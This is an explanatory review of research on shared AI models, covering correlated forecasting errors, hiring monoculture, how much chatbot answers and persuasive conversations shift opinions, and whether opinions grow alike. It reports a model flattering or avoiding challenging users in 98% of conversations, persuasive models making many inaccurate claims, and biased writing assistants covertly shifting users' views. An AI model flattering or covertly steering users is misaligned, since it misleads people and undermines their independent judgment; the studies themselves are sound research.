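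This shows that we need something to compare 0.77 with. It does not show that the similarity between Spiro's models was an illusion, because they were not choosing at random. The paper cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but it does not calculate the fair comparison, which is the figure for people answering the same 568 questions.

One way to test whether models' errors cancel out is to average their forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the forecasts of seven models for 104 football matches. The models' raw probabilities, before subtracting the match results, had a correlation of 0.943. Some of that agreement is harmless because it reflects shared information about which teams are strong. But the averaged forecast scored only about 1% better than a typical single model's, so there were few differences between the models to cancel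 out.

In a second study, Spiro tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the forecasters' collective predictions before the launch with those from the following February. The predictions had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth, as predictions do when news comes in. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between them, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The plausible range ran from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them.

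This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and were far more accurate than any of the three models. The study also measured the pull with models from 2025, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old.

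For the third study, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects, such as health and technology, and compared the subjects on which people and models were overconfident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation fell to −0.28, though one would expect it to rise if people were picking up the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. This is plausible, but each correlation rests on five points, the later one draws on only 60 questions, and chance could easily have produced the change, according to a statistical test. The shared outcomes may also have inflated the earlier correlation.

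If Spiro is right about where the biases come from, a chatbot that misled people would usually do so by confirming a mistake they were already inclined to make, when a colleague might have disagreed.

### How a better shared tool can leave a group worse off

So far the shared source has been just as accurate as the separate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a more accurate shared source may not be better for everyone, even if nothing unusual goes wrong.

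In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

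If two firms choosing from the same candidates both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. A separate evaluator might have ranked first an excellent candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that leads both firms to hire worse people on average when both use it than when neither does. Each firm still does best to use that algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

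In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. All rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings. The table shows the average value of the person each firm hires.

| What the firms use | Firm with its own evaluator | Firm with the algorithm |
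|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 6.21 | – |
| One uses each | 6.14 | 6.38 |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 6.18 |

A firm whose rival uses an evaluator raises its result from 6.21 to 6.38 by switching to the algorithm. A firm whose rival already uses the algorithm also gains by switching, from 6.14 to 6.18. So both switch, and each ends up with 6.18 instead of the 6.21 it would get if both used evaluators.

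The loss here is tiny, and Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a limit on how large it can be. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) In a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms that each choose what is best for themselves still achieve at least half of the best possible total. That still allows a large loss, and they show that the worst case can come close to it. The guarantee requires that every source be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far sources can violate this condition, there is no limit on the loss. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a shared bias that reliably puts the worse candidate first.

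The hiring result does not carry over directly to people who ask about the minimum wage. The firms lose because they compete for the same candidates, and the second firm needs an opinion about whoever is left. Readers don't compete for correct beliefs, so a more accurate shared answer is an improvement for anyone who only wants to be right. The loss can return when people make a decision as a group, for example when a city council relies on its members to bring different information and they have all asked the same chatbot.

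### The case that monoculture does less harm than critics fear

Hedden and Raghavan consider several objections to monoculture and reject two of them. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result.) The most prominent objection is that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every opportunity. But if a hundred people apply to ninety firms and each firm hires one person, ten applicants will be left without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. Monoculture may change who those ten are, but not how many there are, and it isn't clear that it harms any particular social group more than others.

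Experiments with language models show why the fixed number of jobs matters. When Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all, even though the firms used different models. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, with a fixed number of jobs, applicants who found work tended to get jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model, because they had more offers to choose from. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that rejection by every model was rare, although the models resembled each other.

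Hedden and Raghavan also reject an objection about agency, people's ability to improve their prospects by their own efforts. The objection is that a single algorithm might leave a rejected applicant with nothing to try next, or give everyone the same target to game. They answer that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that applying to many firms with different systems mostly favours people who have the time.

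They take two objections about information more seriously. One is the loss of the wisdom of crowds. They agree that several separate algorithms will usually do better than a single one of the same quality, but note that the models behind this argument assume independent errors. Human recruiters already share errors, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with a foreign accent. The realistic alternative to one algorithm is therefore a set of partly correlated judgments, so using one algorithm loses less of the benefit of combining judgments than it would if errors were independent.

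The second, which they call perhaps the most compelling, is a failure to explore. Suppose each patient picks whichever of two treatments has the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start, patients who all see the same record may abandon it and never learn of their mistake. Patients in several separate groups, each with its own record, are less likely to all give up on it. Hedden and Raghavan confirmed this with a proof and simulations. Something similar could happen if chatbots keep citing the same two or three studies. Hedden and Raghavan add that large websites deliberately try out less proven options, and that a few people who ignore the standard recommendation can explore enough for everyone.

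Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to both objections is that one system can combine many algorithms. A company could average the separate algorithms' scores and give every firm the result. Each firm would then benefit from all the available information instead of only part of it. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined system led to the best hires, the separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the combined system may not be practical, because somebody would still have to produce all the separate judgments, which may cost more than a single algorithm saves.

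They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit from finding good candidates that other firms' algorithms missed. That pressure is probably weaker for chatbots. An employer eventually sees how well a new recruit performs, but someone who got a wrong answer about the minimum wage may never find out, and so has no reason to switch to a more accurate chatbot.

Their defence is therefore weaker for chatbot answers than for hiring. Chatbot answers have no equivalent of the fixed number of jobs, so a wrong answer given to one person does not free up a right answer for somebody else. The argument for combining sources still applies, but only if the sources differ enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Weaker models probably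 lowered the majority's score, but shared mistakes did too. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 combinations of their models, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the best one.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains part of why shared errors do not cancel out. It examines how likely models trained on the same data are to all fail on the same case. If the failures come from randomness in training, training more models on that data makes it less likely that all of them will fail. If the data contain nothing about the case, more models do not help, because none of them can learn the answer. For example, if nobody had published a study of a city that doubled its minimum wage, a hundred models trained on everything in print would still have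 no basis for telling a resident of such a city what would happen to jobs.

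## How much an answer changes what a reader believes

A shared error can change the result of a vote only if readers believe it. In the minimum-wage example, a wrong answer turned one supporter in ten against the law, but that assumed share may be much too high or too low. Researchers measure how much a language model's text changes people's opinions by randomly assigning some participants to read the text or talk to the model, then comparing their opinions with those of a group that did something else.

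Most of these experiments used a model instructed to persuade. Someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage usually gets a model without such instructions, and only a few experiments have tested that. The experiments also use different scales. A shift of 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, since both are one fortieth of the range.

### Models with instructions to persuade

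Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, described in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They instructed 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, and recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The published article reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom had more than one conversation. The abstract calls the responses "participants", which makes the sample sound nearly twice as large as it was.

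Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted ratings by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

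Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what makes a model more persuasive. By their estimate, training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point. Post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size but differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would move the user most, and sent the user the one it picked. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive.

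The most effective instruction, to present facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also did better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they made more claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

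The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, factual claims are important to persuasion, and ordinary chatbots' answers are often full of them. An answer that lists eight studies of the minimum wage may persuade people in much the same way, although nobody asked the model to.

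*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during real election campaigns. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles each had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 0–100 scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video adverts, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The American effect may have been smaller because voters there already had firm opinions of both candidates.

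One experiment tested views on economic policy, a topic closer to the minimum wage. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example about rent control or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful. After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of those who had agreed strongly, 34% completely reversed their view.

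This effect is very large, but it compares people's answers before and after the conversation, without a comparison group that had no conversation. Because the researchers selected people for giving a particular answer, some would probably have given a more moderate one the second time anyway. The model could also appeal to a consensus among economists, whereas economists have no such consensus on how the minimum wage affects jobs.

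### Models that simply answer

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested an everyday use of chatbots, looking up historical events. Their 1,912 American participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's summaries, and another read summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being told to favour a side. Two more groups read summaries that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to give a liberal or a conservative framing. All the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate, so the experiment tested the effect of slant rather than error.

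Participants then answered questions about strikes and school curricula, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones, a difference of 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The average was 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative one. Compared with Wikipedia's summaries, the ordinary ones raised the average about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones did. The researchers did not test whether these differences lasted.

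The evidence for an effect from the ordinary summaries is fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, they found no significant difference between these summaries and Wikipedia's in any group. The experiment also cannot show whether GPT-4o's summaries leaned left or Wikipedia's leaned right, since either could leave GPT-4o's readers more liberal than Wikipedia's.

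The choice of events probably made an effect easier to find. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that most people were unfamiliar with the events, and that well-known ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of experiments that tested whether single answers from a search page or voice assistant could shift the votes of 1,736 Americans. These experiments also avoided settled opinions, using candidates for prime minister of Australia so that participants would start out undecided. Most American adults already have some opinion about the minimum wage, so an answer about it would probably move them less than a summary of a forgotten strike.

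A spoken conversation can also shift opinion when the model isn't told to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views. With no assigned stance, the model moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on a 0–10 scale. When told to defend that position, it moved opinion 0.96 points towards it, but when told to defend the opposite position, it moved opinion only 0.38 points the other way.

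The model flattered or avoided challenging users in 98% of the conversations without an assigned stance. Across the experiment, this behaviour was associated with a more pleasant experience but not with more opinion change. Participants rated the model as about equally persuasive whichever instructions it had, although its effects on their opinions differed greatly. People may therefore be poor judges of how much a chatbot has influenced them. The study covers only one subject and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Good arguments that feminism has gone too far may also be harder to find.

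### Suggestions that become the user's own words

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that favoured one side. The model influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments by members of the same team, on 2,582 people in total. Writers again moved towards the assistant's position. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. As some of them typed, the assistant offered phrases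 of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. The opinions of people offered these phrases ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. That is almost 12.5 points out of 100, more than the average effect of Hackenburg's persuasive conversations.

A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a smaller effect. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's side. Most users thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

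The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. The opinions of those who used the biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some users about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. The researchers did not test whether the shift lasted beyond the session.

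These assistants were deliberately biased, so the experiments do not measure the effect of an ordinary product. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the city council about the minimum wage may be more open to the chatbot's slant than someone who only asks it a question.

### Why a warning may help in conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 18, 2026) reports that a short message did help participants resist persuasion. The message explained that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against the participant's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side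 if that opinion was near the middle.

People who saw the warning changed their views about 48% less than people who did not, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling them which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference, and the warning did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand got the 48% figure by averaging the percentage reductions from different topics. When they averaged in points instead, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning.

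DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the change in belief shrank by close to a quarter when they told participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party those participants opposed. The strongest version of this message, which also linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party, reduced the change by 28%. Transcripts show that these participants wrote more and argued more.

Warnings may have worked in conversation but failed with the writing assistant because the user's role is different. In a conversation, the model is a separate speaker whose claims a suspicious user can dispute. With a writing assistant, the user writes the argument, perhaps using some of the assistant's words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. A warning about the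 tool might not interrupt any of these processes. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related problem in which people writing with AI stop searching their memory for ideas and start responding to the ones on the screen. Even a writer who distrusts a suggestion may then spend time thinking about it instead of something else.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. The second writing experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. Nobody has tested the same warning in both settings.

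An ordinary answer resembles a persuasive conversation in that the claims come from the model, but users see no opponent to argue with, and a slanted answer with no false claims gives them little to dispute. Warnings can also do harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the model was correcting misconceptions, so the warning left more people believing those misconceptions. A warning on every chatbot answer could reduce the effect of good answers as well as bad ones.

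### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, usually for money, and had to read or talk about a subject they had not chosen. Hackenburg's participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they averaged seven, so many seem to have been interested. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that people will often have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. Lin's participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made some of them resist and others give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

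The experiments also measured effects over only one session, or a few at most. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The effects could also level off after the first few answers, or disappear as people hear other views.

Above all, most of the experiments do not show what would have happened if people had used another source. The table converts five of the results to a 0–100 scale and shows what each comparison group did.

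| Experiment | Comparison group | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues: biased writing assistant | Wrote without help | almost 12.5 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: persuasive conversation | Had no persuasive conversation | 9.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: persuasive message from GPT-4o | Had no persuasive conversation | 6.1 |
| Frantzi and colleagues: conversation with no assigned stance | Recorded their own views | 3.7 |
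| Shu and colleagues: ordinary summary | Read Wikipedia | 2.5 |

Only Shu and colleagues used a comparison that people might well have read instead. Without a chatbot, someone curious about the minimum wage might have read a newspaper column, searched the web or asked a brother-in-law who owns a restaurant, and any of these could have changed her mind too. If a chatbot's answer moves her 4 points towards a higher minimum wage, and the column would have moved her 3 points the same way, the chatbot has added only 1 point. If the column would have moved her 3 points the other way, the chatbot has made a difference of 7. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) does compare models with people, but few readers would otherwise have spent the time debating an expert. (DeliberationBench, a study that belongs with the question of whether opinions grow more alike, compares chatbots'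 influence with that of organised discussion among citizens.)

### From an average shift to a number of readers

An average shift in opinion does not measure how many people changed their minds. If 120,000 readers move by an average of 0.1 on a five-point scale, each may have moved by a tenth of a point, or 12,000 may have moved by a full point while the rest did not move. In the second case, nobody changed sides if those 12,000 went from mild to strong support.

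An estimate of how many readers change sides therefore needs several assumptions. Suppose that all 120,000 people who ask about the minimum wage in a week read an answer with the same slant in favour of raising it. Without the chatbot, they would have read something like a Wikipedia article. Half of them would then support a $20 minimum wage and half would oppose it, with their opinions spread along a bell curve. Suppose also that the slant moves every reader by 0.14 standard deviations, the average effect of the ordinary summaries in Shu and colleagues.

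The number of readers who change sides is then

R × (Φ(z + d) − Φ(z))

R is the reach and d is the shift in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the share of readers who would have supported the increase anyway. If readers would have split evenly, z is 0. Φ(0.14) is 0.5557, so about 5.6% of readers change sides. These 6,700 people are the opponents who were closest to the middle.

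The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes some of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption | Readers who change sides |
|---|---|
| As above | 6,700 |
| 80% would have supported the increase anyway | 4,400 |
| Readers' views are firmer, so the effect is half as large | 3,300 |
| The effect is half as large, and 40% of it remains after a month | 1,300 |
| The effect equals Hackenburg's average of 9.4 points | 17,600 |

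The 40% comes from Hackenburg's persuasive conversations, because nobody has measured how long the effect of an ordinary answer lasts. The last row also assumes that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. Using a result from a model instructed to persuade would make the estimate more than two and a half times as large.

Even the first row is very uncertain, because its effect size comes from a fairly small experiment. If Shu's four groups were about equal in size, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.27 standard deviations. That means anywhere from about 600 to 12,600 readers could change sides, even if the other assumptions are right.

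In the first row, about one opponent in nine changes sides, close to the one in ten assumed in the vote example. When opponents hold firmer views, about one in eighteen does. One in ten is therefore possible but probably high for an ordinary slanted answer. It could be too low for a flatly false claim, which none of the experiments with ordinary answers tested.

Small effects add up when an answer reaches many people. If six million people ask in the week before the vote, the assumptions in the first row imply that about 334,000 change sides, and halving the effect still leaves about 167,000. Even a fair and accurate answer will change some people's minds, so better review could prevent only the changes that happen because the answer is worse than it should have been.

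## Whether the opinions of many users grow more alike

The estimates of how many readers change sides assumed that a slanted answer moves everyone by the same amount, which changes the average opinion but leaves people as far apart as before. A country's average view of a $20 minimum wage could move from mild opposition to mild support, for example, while people remained just as divided. *Homogenization of opinion* is a fall in the spread of views across a population. It can happen without a change in the average, as when the strongest supporters and opponents of such a wage both soften their views.

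### A simple averaging formula

Suppose people rate their support for a higher minimum wage from 0 to 10, and a chatbot's answer amounts to a position m on the same scale. Each reader moves a fraction a of the way towards it, so someone who starts at x ends up at

(1 − a)x + am

The average moves toward the chatbot's position, *m*, by *a* times the gap between them. The distance between any two readers' opinions is multiplied by 1 − *a*, and so is the standard deviation. If the average is 5, the standard deviation is 2.5, *m* is 6 and *a* is 0.1, the average rises to 5.1 and the standard deviation falls to 2.25. If *m* were 5, the average would not move, but the standard deviation would still fall to 2.25. By this formula, a balanced answer makes opinions as much alike as a slanted one does.

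If the effects didn't fade and readers moved another tenth of the remaining distance each time they asked, ten answers would bring the average to 5.65 and cut the standard deviation to 0.87. Because the effects do fade, the narrowing would be smaller. If people ask once a month and lose 60% of their accumulated shift between answers, roughly as Hackenburg's participants did, the standard deviation would eventually vary between about 2.1 just after an answer and 2.3 just before the next.

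The effect also depends on how many people use the chatbot. If half the population does, one exposure brings the whole population's average to 5.05 and its standard deviation to 2.38. Even if repeated use eventually brought every user to exactly 6, the non-users' differences would keep the population's standard deviation at about 1.8. A popular chatbot could also make the country more divided while making its users more alike. If the chatbot's position were 9 and every user eventually reached it, the standard deviation would rise to about 2.7, because half the population would be at 9 and the rest would be spread around 5.

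### What ten-minute conversations did to the spread

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) report in *DeliberationBench* that participants' opinions changed but did not grow more alike. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each of them one of twelve topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals, including a wealth tax, photo identification for voters and rules on how human a chatbot may seem. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six models, among them GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, while the rest chatted with a model about travel. The conversations lasted about ten minutes. A suggested opening message asked the model to be a discussion partner and help the participant explore their own views, and nobody told the models to persuade.

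Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with those of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers first survey a random sample of citizens, who then read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. All 65 proposals came from four of these polls, held between 2019 and 2023, so the researchers could check whether chatbots and organized discussion moved opinion the same way.

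Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a chatbot, while the travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, but participants rated the conversations quite differently, scoring GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities. Hewitt and colleagues see the match with deliberative polls as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial. They add that a chatbot may produce the same shift by a different and less desirable process, and that the experts who write a poll's briefing material must also choose what to include.

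The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 points on a 0–10 scale in the deliberative polls. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the proposals about chatbots. The rise was statistically significant on its own, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so that difference may be due to chance. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations.

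This is evidence against the averaging formula, at least for a single conversation. If a is 0.1, the standard deviation should have fallen by 0.25 from 2.5, but the results show no sign of a fall. The formula may fail because it assumes that the chatbot takes the same position with everyone. If the chatbot's position instead rises by s points for every point that a user's opinion is above the average, the standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − a(1 − s). It stays the same if s is 1. If s is 1.4, the chatbot gives people a more extreme version of their own views, and the standard deviation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, as they did in the experiments on pandering.

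The formula also assumes that people who start with the same opinion react to an answer in the same way. If their reactions vary around the formula's prediction with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, that variation widens the spread of opinions as much as a 10% pull narrows it. This much variation is plausible, because individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the others, though some of that change was probably people answering the same question inconsistently.

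The experiment covered one conversation per person, in one country, and more than half of the proposals were about chatbots. Neither it nor Spiro's null result for forecasters can rule out a slow convergence over years of use. But the experiment shows that, whichever company's model they use, people can keep their disagreements and still shift in the same direction, which is enough to change the result of a close vote.

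### Choices that people keep for themselves

Research on computer code suggests another reason why a shared tool may not make people's conclusions alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that lets other people reproduce their random steps. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Its use grew about three times as fast after ChatGPT launched, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9% of the programs that set a seed.

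The text of the programs also became more alike, mostly in mundane parts such as the names of variables and the commands for loading data. The contestants' approaches to the problems remained as varied as before. The same was true among people who had been competing since before ChatGPT. In one further test, though, contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches. Burtch argues that people kept control of the choices they cared about and left the rest to the AI, whose defaults then spread.

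Kaggle rewards contestants who find a better method than their rivals, and public opinion has no similar reward. But it still matters whether people have reached a conclusion before they consult a chatbot. Someone who asks for a letter in favour of a higher minimum wage has already chosen a side, so a thousand such letters may share their arguments without making opinions more alike. If they ask whether the minimum wage *should* rise, they leave the conclusion to the chatbot as well. Opinions are therefore more likely to grow alike on questions that people haven't thought about.

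### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times on March 28, 2026, reached a more optimistic conclusion. In it, John Burn-Murdoch simulated political conversations between users and popular chatbots. The simulated users' opinions came from a large American survey, the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Grok pulled most users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left, but all four pulled hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. Burn-Murdoch also found that conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism, were over-represented among people who post on social media, while the chatbots almost never endorsed them.

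This analysis simulated changes in users' opinions rather than measuring them in real people. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), reports that Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's new position by giving 80% weight to the original opinion and 20% to the chatbot's answer. That is the averaging formula with *a* = 0.2, so the size of the pull was an assumption. Rosen-Birch adds that the research cited to support it tested models that were instructed to persuade. The analysis does provide evidence that the chatbots' answers were usually more moderate than a hardliner's views, but it doesn't show whether hardliners would accept those answers. The real people in *DeliberationBench* did not become more moderate overall.

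Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones here, because the result depends on which model plays them. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) began with populations split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Most of the simulated people usually drifted towards agreement when Meta's Llama played them, but they stayed split almost exactly in half for 100 rounds when Google's Gemma did. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found similar differences among newer models. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 simulated discussions and found that a neutral chatbot had more influence in groups of like-minded people than in mixed groups. This makes sense because a like-minded group otherwise hears only its own views, but Grisold and Schneider offer it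 as a hypothesis for others to test on people.

### When agreement is an improvement

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public and that language models are shifting it back (reported in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). If experts are usually right about the effects of vaccines or rent control, people who move towards their views will hold fewer false beliefs. Agreeing on the facts may also make it easier for them to settle political disputes.

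In *Pro-social media*, Matthews compares chatbots with American television news of the 1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three networks. Viewers had a common picture of events, but it was narrow and relied heavily on official sources. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Within a few years the consensus had changed and Smith could say the same things about the civil rights movement without trouble, but it had at first suppressed a view that most people would now defend.

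The averaging formula shows how both sides can have a point. Suppose a question is purely factual, the truth is at 3 on the scale, and the chatbot's position is 6. At first, with opinions spread along a bell curve around 5, about 23% of people are within one point of the truth. If everyone ends up at 6, nobody is that close, and nobody is left to point out the mistake. Yet the average squared error falls from 10.25 to 9, because the people who were at 9 or 10 have also moved to 6. On the parts of a question that depend on values, experts have no special authority, so moving towards their opinions isn't progress.

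Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, doubt that any moderating effect will last. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to flatter its users. They point out that Facebook did not intend to polarize anyone when it began ranking posts by popularity, and that chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories in experiments because researchers had designed them to challenge users. Their prediction is based on incentives, and companies also have reasons to avoid a reputation for flattery. But if Brady and Finkel are right, the danger is that users will become more divided, not that their opinions will grow more alike.

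### Feedback through training data

Companies train new models partly on text that people wrote after using the old ones, so a model's influence on its users can affect the positions of later models. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the chatbot's position as fixed.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks what happens to rare knowledge when common knowledge becomes easier to get. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. In his simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped curve whose long tails represent unusual ideas. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn something from the whole curve, to learn with less effort from an AI that covers only the middle, or to learn nothing. The public's picture of the truth combines the 100 most recent things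 anyone learned. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that picture covers the full range of what there is to know.

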